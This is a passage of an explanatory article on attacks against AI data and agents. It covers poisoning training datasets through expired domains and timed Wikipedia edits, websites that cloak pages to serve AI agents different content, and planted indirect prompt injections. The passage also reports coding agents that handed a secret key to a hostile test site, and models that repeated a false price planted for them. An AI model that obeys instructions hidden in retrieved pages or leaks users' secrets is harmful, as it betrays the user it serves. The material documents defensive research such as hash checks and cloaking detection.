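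A reviewer disguised as an ordinary customer would be harder to single out, but the shops' defenses would stop it more often. OpenAI would then have to guess whether a refusal came from a cautious shop or a scammer. Using both kinds of visit seems better. The named crawler gets access for the full review, and occasional unannounced visits test whether customers receive the same page. OpenAI doesn't say in its crawler documentation or ad policies whether it makes unannounced visits.

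OpenAI forbids advertisers to use deceptive redirects or to hide policy-violating content from reviewers. It keeps monitoring ads after approval, partly through user feedback, and may pause an ad while it investigates. People who click on an ad get the page that the advertiser serves to customers, so their reports can reveal content that was never served to OAI-AdsBot. Search engines have always had such reports from users, as Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, but a person who reads only an AI agent's answer never sees the page and so has nothing to report.

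## Image datasets whose links changed after labelling

The image datasets that developers use to train AI models are lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption. Years can pass between the day a curator adds an image's address and the day someone downloads the image for training. Suppose a gardening site posts a photo of an apple in 2021, and a curator adds the photo's address to a dataset with the caption "ripe apple on a branch". In 2022 the site's owner lets the domain name expire and someone else buys it. A researcher who downloads the dataset's images in 2023 gets whatever the new owner has put at that address, still with the apple caption.

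### Why the datasets contain only links

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, say that curators distribute links instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The best-known lists of links come from LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets for machine learning. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, has more than five billion entries. LAION (2023) describes its datasets as links to public web content, without any images.

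The images take up far more space than the list of links to them. According to the PyPI documentation for *img2dataset*, a popular download tool, fetching LAION-5B's images took ten machines seven days and produced 240 terabytes of files. The list for a later English-language version, with roughly two billion entries, takes up 467 gigabytes.

Most captions in these datasets come from the code of the web page where the image appeared, and people rarely looked at the images to label them. LAION screened its images with automated filters, which fill the moderator's role here. It ran them on the copies it had downloaded, but models are trained on copies that each user downloads later.

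### A buyer who controls the address but not the caption

Carlini and colleagues studied whether someone could use this gap for *poisoning*, which means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend. They call their version split-view poisoning. In their main case, the content changes between visits because the domain has a new owner by the second one, although the name suggests a server that shows two visitors different pages at the same moment.

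The threat model is an adversary with little money and no inside access. The adversary can read the published list and change what a small number of its addresses return, but can't edit captions or add or remove entries. The model also assumes that the curators and the makers of download tools are honest. The attack works only if users don't check that the images they download match the ones the curator collected.

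This meets both of Bishop and Dilger's conditions for an exploitable flaw, and timing is much easier for the attacker than in the Unix case. Someone who owns the domain doesn't need to know when a download will happen, because every download while they own it gets the new content.

### The price of expired domains

To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain name in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it didn't exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that speculators were holding for resale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset a fixed budget would cover.

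| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 (2022 prices) | Buyable for $1,000 (2023 prices) | Downloads a month, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 5 |
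| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The study's text gives 0.02% to 0.79% as the share of images that $1,000 would buy, but that range seems to be left over from the first version. In that version, from February 2023, Carlini and colleagues gave it as the share for $10,000. They later recalculated the table for $1,000, which lowered the range to between 0.01% and 0.61%, but the old figures stayed in the text. The correction makes little difference to the argument. A budget ten times larger buys at most about twice as many images, because the cheapest ones are bought first.

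By one estimate, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released on August 30, 2022, $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

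### Who was still downloading

An expired domain affects only people who download the images after someone else buys it. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so they did not poison any data.

The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers. To identify real dataset downloads, they counted a network address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the address's requests to the domains also had to be for images in that dataset. By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number was probably higher, because the count missed downloads spread over several machines and downloads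 of only a subset, which is how many people use the billion-image lists.

In the logs, 77% of the traffic also carried the same User-Agent, which the img2dataset tool sends by default and which identifies it as an outdated version of Firefox. A site's owner could therefore recognize most dataset downloads and serve them different content, much as cloaking sites do with Google's crawler. The curator could visit the same address with an ordinary browser and see nothing wrong.

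### Looking for poisoned images

To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. Exact comparison of the images also flagged two other domains, but in both cases the registration had lapsed without a change of owner, and the site had re-encoded its pictures.

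LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only numerical summaries of the images, and by that measure about 175 million had changed between November 2021 and April 2022. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against large-scale poisoning at the time, but much weaker evidence that nobody replaced a few hundred pictures on an obscure domain.

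Replacing a few hundred or a thousand images might be enough to change how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues trained a model that matches images with text on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some of the images. They used 1,000 altered images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. In one test, they tried to make the model mistake ten chosen pictures for particular wrong objects, and succeeded for 60% of them. In another, they tried to make a safety filter reject ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded about 90% of the time. The replaced images in each test came from domains that were for sale for no more than $1,000 in total. The percentages are rough because they come from a single trained model and twenty targets, but they show that an adversary can manipulate a model without changing the captions.

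### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Storing a copy of all the content would prevent split-view poisoning, and some datasets are distributed as stored copies. Wikipedia, for example, forbids crawlers from copying its live site but publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which AI developers use as training text. At the time of the study, the English edition made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month.

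Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. In *frontrunning poisoning*, someone makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot process reaches the article. Volunteers revert the edit on the live site, but it stays in the snapshot, and every model developer who downloads the snapshot gets the bad version. Unlike the content in the image lists, which changes after it is checked, the article is copied before moderators can correct it. A hash check wouldn't detect the vandalism, because everyone who downloads the snapshot gets identical bytes.

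Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits themselves, to estimate how predictable the snapshots were and how quickly volunteers reverted bad edits. Because the snapshot process copied articles in a regular order, they could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. Roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They concluded that malicious edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles.

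The researchers acknowledge that nobody could edit on that scale without running into Wikipedia's rate limits and bans. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through. Someone targeting one article could try again after each reversion. For 35 other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These estimates are less reliable because the researchers identified reversions by searching for telltale words in edit comments, and none of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia.

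They propose two remedies. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If the process takes 24 hours and a bad edit survives for 2.5 hours, which was the average on English Wikipedia, the chance that the article's turn falls within that interval is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%.

Random order would thus protect about 90% of articles from an edit of average duration. It would be less effective against people who keep restoring their edits from new accounts, or who choose neglected articles where vandalism lasts longer.

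The second remedy is to hold the snapshot back for about a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make during that time before releasing it. Half of all reversions happened within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the share of vandalism left in the released snapshot from 50% to 10%. But those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, and a subtle change that looks reasonable to human readers could survive any delay. The remedy uses only trusted editors' reversions because a vandal could otherwise use the delay to delete good text.

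### Hash checks and the images they discard

Carlini and colleagues recommend that curators of the image lists publish a cryptographic hash of every image. The download tool computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. Because the tool checks the same copy that the model will train on, it catches images changed by a domain's new owner as well as images that a server changes only for dataset downloads.

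The researchers had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had a matching hash. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would have discarded 62% of the images still online and left a third of the original dataset.

Websites change images for many harmless reasons, such as resizing, cropping, re-encoding or uploading a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues don't break down the 1.8 million mismatches by cause. Their search of the same dataset found only one suspicious domain, which turned out to serve advertisements, so most of the discarded images were probably harmless.

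A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M already included perceptual hashes. But an adversary can alter a picture so that its perceptual hash still matches, so the hash is a good test only for accidental changes.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the study's attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The reviewers have a point about novelty, since hashes are an old and well-understood remedy. But the reply is the stronger argument, because people were still downloading these datasets and the hashes were mostly missing.

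The recommendation was adopted for six of the ten datasets, the four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions sets. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. COYO-700M had a perceptual hash, and VGG Face had no hash. LAION's earlier hashes for LAION-5B covered only the text of each link and caption, so they would have matched whatever image the link returned.

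LAION-400M's curators adopted the hash check but made it optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

### What has changed since 2023

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION had computed hashes of the images in March 2023, in response to the poisoning study, and it now compared them with lists from child-protection organizations (LAION, 2024). This let it remove 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. It released the result as Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion entries.

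Those images had passed LAION's original filters. A hash check alone would have kept them in the dataset, just as a Wikipedia snapshot preserves vandalism. A hash also detects only changes made after it is computed. If a picture had changed by March 2023 and LAION hashed the new version, that version would pass.

LAION writes that comparing hashes allows only previously checked images into a training set, but this depends on the user running the comparison. Carlini and colleagues added the option to img2dataset, but it is still off by default in version 1.47.0. With it off, the tool still records a hash of each file it receives but does not check the file against the curator's copy. The tool's PyPI page recommends verification to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it rejects some images that are still good.

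People still use these lists. An English-language version of LAION's Re-LAION had 1,781 downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in one month of 2026. These were downloads of the list, and it is unknown how many of those users then fetched the images or verified them.

Carlini and colleagues found three newer lists without hashes, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all published in 2023 after the first version of their paper. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of the images in each list were already on expired domains. LAION's *Open by default*, a catalog of its projects, includes a dataset of 1.3 billion video links, from which LAION has downloaded 80 million videos. These links lead to particular video platforms, so expired domains should be less of a problem.

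Governments have taken up the recommendations. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls both kinds of poisoning viable threats. It advises curators to publish hashes and users to check them, and it endorses random or delayed snapshots. Its figures of $60, $1,000 and 6.5% all come from the 2023 study, so it adds official backing but no new evidence. NSA also suggests that curators periodically download the images again to check for changes. This would catch most lapsed domains, but not a server that sends the curator different images from the ones it sends everyone else.

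Recent research has moved toward text, and toward poison that is already on the page when the crawler arrives. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that strangers can post on other people's websites. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without posting anything. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When they inserted test comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to select training data. Multiplied together,

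0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set. This comparison slightly overstates the attack, because 0.13% is the chance of success per page, and an adversary would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share of it. But an adversary may need only a fixed number of documents. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that about 250 can plant a hidden behavior in a language model, whatever the size of its training set. At a 0.13% success rate, an adversary would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place that many.

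Hashes and faithful snapshots don't help here because the first copy is already poisoned. The filters examine the same stored text that the model learns from, so there is no gap between check and use, but they miss some of the poisoned text. How much harm that text does is less clear. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, and the models came to prefer that company. Further training on ordinary conversations weakened the preference, leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million.

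## Websites that answer AI agents differently from browsers

When a site serves AI agents different content than it serves browsers, the agents' users are unlikely to complain, because they read only the agent's answer. In 2025, researchers built test pages to show what such a site could do.

### Two staged demonstrations

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) argued that agents are easy to recognize because many run on the same few automation tools and some vendors publish the details that identify their agents. A hostile site could therefore send people and security crawlers a harmless page and send agents one containing an indirect prompt injection.

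To test this, Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built a small internal website with documentation for programmers. The server sent browsers the documentation, but when it detected an agent, it sent a page asking the agent to identify itself with a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski opened the site with Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

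The paper gives no number of trials, so "all cases" may mean three. It also has no comparison in which every visitor received the hostile page. The agents might have given up the key as readily without cloaking, which was meant to hide the request from anyone who checked the address later. The server also had to recognize only one tool, which Zychlinski had chosen. The result gives reason for concern about how 2025 models handled secrets, but it is weak evidence of how reliably a stranger's site could identify agents in general.

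SPLX, which sells AI security products, describes two further tests in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). For the first, it invented a designer from Portland, Oregon, and gave her a website. The site showed people an ordinary portfolio but served AI products a page that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed made-up failures and ethical violations. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, repeated the false account, and SPLX writes that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity, an AI search engine, flagged the inconsistency. Because the designer didn't exist, the products probably had no other source to check the page against, as they would for a well-known person.

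The second test used a fictional job and five fictional candidates, each with a résumé on its own page. For one candidate, the server sent AI products a version with grander job titles and added leadership claims. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés that people saw, she scored 26 and came last.

SPLX changed both the candidate's résumé and the way the model received all five résumés. The other four candidates scored exactly the same both times (78, 38, 34 and 27), which suggests that the change to the résumé made the difference. Candidates have always been able to exaggerate, but cloaking hides the lie from the people best placed to spot it, because a recruiter or former employer who opens the page sees only the modest version.

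In both demonstrations, particular products accepted the copy they received without comparing it with the one served to a browser. The researchers built every page themselves, so the demonstrations cannot show how often real sites exploit this.

### How PARALLAX separates cloaking from ordinary change

Chen and colleagues built a system called PARALLAX to measure what real sites do, and ran it in October 2026 on the 10,000 most popular domains in a public ranking. They excluded domains that had no ordinary web page, blocked a browser or duplicated another domain, which left 4,705 sites.

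PARALLAX visits a page as Chrome, then under 15 other identities in random order, then as Chrome again, with a third Chrome visit at a random point in between. With two seconds between requests, the series takes a minute or two. In the main survey, all visits came from one university network and imitated Chrome's way of connecting. The identities differed only in their User-Agent, except for one that also asked for a text-only format.

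The Chrome visits at the start and end measure how much the page changes on its own. Write b1 and b2 for those two copies and a for the copy sent to a declared agent. PARALLAX breaks the main text of each copy into overlapping five-word sequences. The distance d between two copies is the share of their distinct sequences that appear in only one of them. The change attributed to the agent's name is

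min(d(b1, a), d(b2, a)) − d(b1, b2).

Suppose the two browser copies of a news page are 0.20 apart because its headlines rotate. If the agent's copy is 0.21 from the nearer browser copy, subtracting 0.20 gives 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.05. If the site sends the agent only the opening paragraph, that distance might be 0.80 and the result 0.60, so PARALLAX flags the page.

One added sentence barely changes this measure on a long page, so PARALLAX also counts the words in sentences missing from both of those browser copies and subtracts the amount of text that normally changes on the page. Either measure can trigger a flag.

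The third Chrome visit is a control. PARALLAX analyzes it like any other visitor, but because the browser is the same, any difference PARALLAX finds is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues used half of the sites to set thresholds that kept false alarms to at most 1% of sites. On the other half, the same thresholds gave a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

They also tried the naive method, which compares one later copy with the first browser copy and counts any difference in the text. It flagged 7.2% of sites on the third Chrome visit and 7.7% to 8.9% on visits under the AI names. The Chrome flags were false positives, on about 340 of the 4,705 sites. An auditor who fetched each page once as a browser and once as ChatGPT would report that about one site in twelve treated ChatGPT differently, even though a second visit by the same browser would have produced nearly as many differences.

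On 1,480 test pages, PARALLAX detected 97% of the changes that the researchers had planted and flagged no unmodified pages. It was weakest on small deletions and found only 42% of the smallest ones. Overall detection fell to 77% when it had a single browser copy for comparison.

### Refusals

The most common difference was a refusal. Chen and colleagues counted a refusal when all three Chrome visits to a site succeeded but a named visitor received an error, a blocking page or a test to check that it was human, or got no response within 25 seconds.

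| Declared name | What the name belongs to | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, third visit | Browser (control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | Browser | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown bot | Invented research crawler | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's fetcher for user requests | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | Perplexity's fetcher for user requests | 20.3% | 3.4% |
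| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's fetcher for user requests | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests | A common programming library | 23.1% | 2.6% |

Between 17.7% and 27.8% of sites refused requests that declared an AI name. Sites refused requests under the names of Google's crawler and a common programming library about as often, so they weren't only targeting AI. They mostly refused known names of automated visitors, and the invented crawler got through more often because its name was on fewer blocklists.

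Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver pages for site owners and filter their traffic, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of these refusals. Of the sites behind Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot. Of those behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but almost none refused the unknown bot, which suggests a rule that targets AI agents by name.

Site owners can state which crawlers they allow in a public file called robots.txt, but the file doesn't reliably predict which ones the site will serve. Among refusals of fetchers that act on a user's request, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid the fetcher. Of the sites that did forbid such a fetcher, 62% served it anyway.

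In a sample of 2,047 less popular sites, the refusal rate for on-demand fetchers fell to between 7.8% and 10.9%, while about a fifth of the sites still refused training crawlers. Refusal rates also varied with the network. For AI names, they were 13.4% to 22.7% from a home connection and 6.6% to 16.4% from an Australian data center, although those visits covered only homepages and a smaller group of sites.

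All these visitors used the agents' names without being the agents. Chen and colleagues also tested a real agent, Claude's own web-fetching tool, which sites can verify because its requests come from Anthropic's published addresses. They gave it 180 pages that had refused their unverified requests under the name Claude-User, and it retrieved 77% of them. The tool itself declined to fetch another 14%, for reasons such as a site's robots.txt, and sites blocked only 2%. Most of the original refusals apparently happened because the visitor couldn't prove it was Claude.

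An outside moderator checking pages on an agent's behalf can copy the agent's User-Agent to try to get the same page, but many sites that allow the real agent will block the moderator.

### Effects on agents' answers

Chen and colleagues next tested whether these differences affected what a user would learn. They gave six open-weight models the agent's copy and the browser's copies of 331 pages with altered content and 38 that had refused an agent. Each model wrote a three-sentence summary and answered a question about what the site offered. A model from another company then judged whether a user would get materially different information.

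When given two browser copies of the same page, the models gave materially different answers up to 25% of the time. The effects below are percentage-point increases over that baseline, and the ranges cover the six models.

| What the agent received | Increase in materially different answers |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 83 to 100 points |
| A shortened page | 61 to 78 points |
| A different page | 31 to 60 points |

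A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons. The large figure for refusals is less alarming than it looks, since a model that has only an error message can hardly describe the site. An agent can recognize a refusal and tell the user that it couldn't read the page, but it has no such clue when a complete, altered page arrives. The models had only the page to work from, whereas a commercial product could search for another source.

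### Text that only agents receive

Sites altered content for requests under AI names much less often than they refused those requests. The alteration rates ran from 3.2% to 4.6%, compared with 2.9% for the unknown bot, so 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points were specific to AI names. Some of these changes were harmless. Some sites send browsers a nearly empty page that scripts then fill in, but send known crawlers the finished page because many crawlers don't run scripts.

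Zychlinski and SPLX had warned about a narrower practice, in which sites write text for AI systems and withhold it from people. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the text that only agents had received, then read the suspicious passages themselves. They found four such sites among the 4,705, or fewer than one in a thousand. Two served documentation for coding agents, a third introduced its documentation with a note to AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the pages it served to agents.

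Most text aimed at models was public. PARALLAX's list of telltale phrases matched pages on 77 sites, and 76 of them sent the same text to browsers. Some owners also address models through llms.txt, a public file that describes a site to language models. On about 70 sites, this file included instructions on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. When the six models answered questions where such an instruction mattered, 56.9% of answers agreed with it, compared with 50.0% when the researchers had removed it. Warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted barely changed the gap, which was then 6.7 points.

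The results from the four sites are quite reassuring for agents reading well-known websites, because a refusal is by far the more likely problem and none of the four tried anything like Zychlinski's theft of a key. But a criminal who wanted to trap agents would more likely use an obscure new site than one of the web's most popular domains. Search cloaking was just as uneven, and far more common for some searches than for others. PARALLAX also looked at no more than three pages per site and skipped login, cart and search pages, where a user relying on an agent might have the most to lose. Its visits covered one week, and it compares only text, so it would miss a swapped photograph or a changed link.

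### TIME's sponsored pages for AI agents

Chen and colleagues don't name the news publisher, but they match it to a reported case from the summer of 2026 involving TIME magazine. In June, TIME began producing a plain-text Markdown version of its pages, without the design and images. On July 28 it started placing advertisements in that version. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* named Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute among the first buyers.

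The ads consist of questions and answers about the advertiser and are labeled as sponsored. Mobian, an advertising technology company, builds them with TIME and later asks AI search engines the same questions to see how the brand appears in the answers. Its co-founder, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that influencing an agent may matter more than influencing a person, because a change in ChatGPT's answers about a brand could reach a great many people.

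Two developers soon examined the pages themselves. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested one health article repeatedly from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent. Chrome, Safari and Googlebot each received 303,235 bytes. Search or training crawlers from Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, as identified by the User-Agent, received 13,409 bytes of Markdown from the same address. That article had no ad, but the agent version of a page on the best inventions of 2025 contained a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, which the version for people didn't mention.

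Lane (2026) had published a similar test two days earlier in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*. About a quarter of the pages served to agents carried an ad between the headline and the article, and the ad made up 41% to 70% of the page. TIME's llms.txt file barred Anthropic's agents, but the server sent them articles and ads.

The two accounts disagree on whether TIME refused two OpenAI fetchers, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. Schmalbach reported that it did. Lane at first found the same and built a theory about TIME's business strategy on it, but the refusals disappeared when Lane repeated the requests with a different program. Lane attributed the error to the first program, curl, whose way of opening an encrypted connection had probably revealed it as a script using a borrowed name. PARALLAX, which copies Chrome's way of connecting, later received TIME's agent page under every AI name it tried,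 which supports Lane's correction.

This is cloaking, whatever TIME's motives, because TIME deliberately served different content to different kinds of visitor. Cloaking is not necessarily deceptive, but Perplexity, which licenses TIME's content, decided that this was. Digiday reported in August that Perplexity had blocked the ads from influencing its agents and had warned publishers who use such ads that they could lose standing in its search index. Perplexity didn't explain how it defined deception or how the blocking worked.

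Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, rejected the charge in The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). He called the format transparent and said that TIME had shown Perplexity the Markdown page and the human page's source code side by side. Unlike SPLX's false biography, TIME's ads carry a label, so an agent that reads the whole page can tell who paid for the text.

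The label may not reach the user, though. Many AI systems split a long page into pieces and retrieve only those that match a question. Lane pointed out that a piece from the middle of an ad would carry TIME's name but no notice that it was sponsored. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* observed that even if the notice reaches the model, no settled standard requires the model to pass it on.

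Sponsored text could also remain in AI products after the ad campaign ends. Howard told The Media Copilot that AI products visit some TIME articles more often than TIME sees those articles cited, and concluded that the products must be storing what they read. That would benefit advertisers but create a problem for a moderator who checks the page after the ad is gone. The evidence is weak, though, because TIME would see the same pattern if its count missed some citations.

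### Formats, payment and decoys

Site owners mostly give practical reasons for treating agents differently. Markdown reduces the number of tokens a model has to read, by an average of 90% according to an executive quoted by Digiday. Roush (2026) reports in *The Economist is testing content read by AI agents* that in May The Economist was trying agent-readable versions of pages outside its paywall, mainly marketing copy and sales material.

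Even when a site converts its pages to Markdown without intending to deceive, a moderator can check different content from what a person or AI model sees. TIME's Markdown version omits the pictures and includes sponsored text that the browser version lacks, so a moderator who reviews only one version misses part of the other.

A moderator can request a site's Markdown if the site offers it to any visitor that asks, instead of deciding by the visitor's name. In the PARALLAX survey, only 0.3% of sites refused a request for Markdown from a visitor posing as Chrome. Among the sites whose Markdown differed from the browser's page, 19 used it to address AI systems. Three of those tried to steer the model, including one where a company told assistants which categories not to put the company in.

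Websites also have financial reasons to treat AI agents differently. For decades, search engines sent websites visitors, who earned the owners money through advertising and subscriptions. An AI answer may use a page without sending anyone to it, and Cloudflare argues that the old relationship is changing. Sites also pay to serve the agents' requests. An executive quoted in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* said that the savings from blocking bots could almost cover the bot-blocking company's fee.

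Some owners therefore admit only crawlers whose operators pay. An executive of The Atlantic said, "You can crawl if you have a deal with us," according to Axios' *Brands told to act fast on AI commerce* (2026). Other owners charge for each visit. In the PARALLAX survey, 3.9% of the refusals sent to visitors using AI names were requests for payment. Cloudflare also lets owners block AI crawlers only on the parts of a site that carry ads. A crawler subject to this rule gets accurate copies of some pages and nothing from others, which could give it a lopsided picture of the site.

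Websites can also serve AI agents ads that human readers don't see. Fast Company Middle East notes that charging per visit has not yet brought publishers meaningful revenue and that licensing deals go mainly to large outlets. Advertisers may pay publishers that AI companies won't. A second company, Oasy, already sells publishers software that inserts messages for bots, hidden from human readers.

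Some sites use decoys to defend against scrapers, which are programs that copy content in bulk. They send suspected scrapers through endless worthless pages to slow them down, or feed them misleading text. Cloudflare offers such a service, called AI Labyrinth, and Chen and colleagues cite several academic proposals to cloak pages as protection against agents. The owner's aim is reasonable, but the server has to guess which visitors are scrapers. A moderator mistaken for a scraper reviews a decoy, and an agent mistaken for one may give its user an answer based on text that the owner never meant anyone to believe. PARALLAX made only a few dozen requests per site, so it may never have triggered decoys that appear only after a visitor behaves like a bulk scraper.

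### Cloaking that only a verified fetcher could see

The PARALLAX survey misses almost all cloaking that relies on checking a visitor's IP address. Its requests didn't come from an AI company's published addresses, so a site that checked could detect that they weren't really from ChatGPT or Claude. The site could then refuse them or return the ordinary page, while serving an altered version to the real agent. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their rates of altered content as a lower limit on cloaking of this kind.

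Their test with Claude's fetching tool shows only part of this. They sent the tool 326 addresses and recorded whether each attempt produced content, a blocking page, a refusal by the tool or an error. This method measures access well, but finding altered text requires the exact copy that the server sent. A product may filter or summarize a page before showing anything, so its output can differ from the browser's version because of that processing as well as any changes the site made.

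Zychlinski proposes that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors. This would make cloaking harder, and there is already an incentive to do it because, in one part of the survey, 61% of the refusals a program received under AI names disappeared when it identified itself as Chrome. But disguise would also prevent site owners from refusing agents or charging them. Chen and colleagues prefer that agents prove their identity, for instance by signing their requests.

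Proof of identity would get honest agents past many refusals, but cloaking sites could use it too, which would make them harder for outsiders to catch. Lane and Schmalbach could read TIME's ads because the server accepted a name that anyone can copy. If TIME had shown the ads only to visitors from the AI companies' published addresses, both developers would have received the ordinary page or a refusal. The AI companies could still check for cloaking by sending requests from their own addresses and comparing the results with a browser's, as Google's researchers did when they studied search cloaking. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could repeat their whole survey this way in an afternoon.

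## Instructions hidden in retrieved pages and the scanners that look for them

Browsers receive much text that they never display. On nearly all the sites where PARALLAX found wording aimed at AI systems, browsers received it too, but a person looking at the screen could easily have missed it. A human reviewer may therefore judge different text from what a model reads, even when the server sends both the same page.

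### How a page's text enters the model's input

In a small experiment described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions for AI assistants in it. The page gave the price of an annual subscription as £52, but one instruction told the assistant to say that it was free. Saxton then asked a home-built system of agents about the bins.

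A question like this typically goes through five steps:

1. The assistant's software sends the model the user's question, along with the developer's instructions and a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model responds with a request to run the web-fetching tool on the council's address.
3. The tool, an ordinary program, downloads the page and usually converts it to plain text or Markdown.
4. The software adds this text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
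5. The model generates its reply from everything in that input, which now includes both the real price and the sentence asking for a false one.

Andrews (2026) explains in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that the user's request and the page reach the model as one stream of text. Nothing in the text determines which instructions the model should follow. Developers can label the page as a tool result and train the model to distrust instructions in it, but the model learns this distrust from training, and unfamiliar wording may get past it.

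A model can't ignore every instruction on a page. A programmer who asks an agent to install a package, for example, wants it to follow the documentation. Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, planted instructions on a test site and opened it with three Claude models running in Claude Code, a coding tool. By default, the models found the instructions and didn't act on them. When a user asked them to do what the site said, they complied in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they illustrate the difficulty, because the user had more or less permitted the site to instruct the model.

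The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, *Not What You've Signed Up For*. The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Saxton's other five instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, start another agent and email configuration files to an outside address. An assistant without those tools couldn't have complied. But a false price can do harm without any tools if the user believes it.

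### How often models obey

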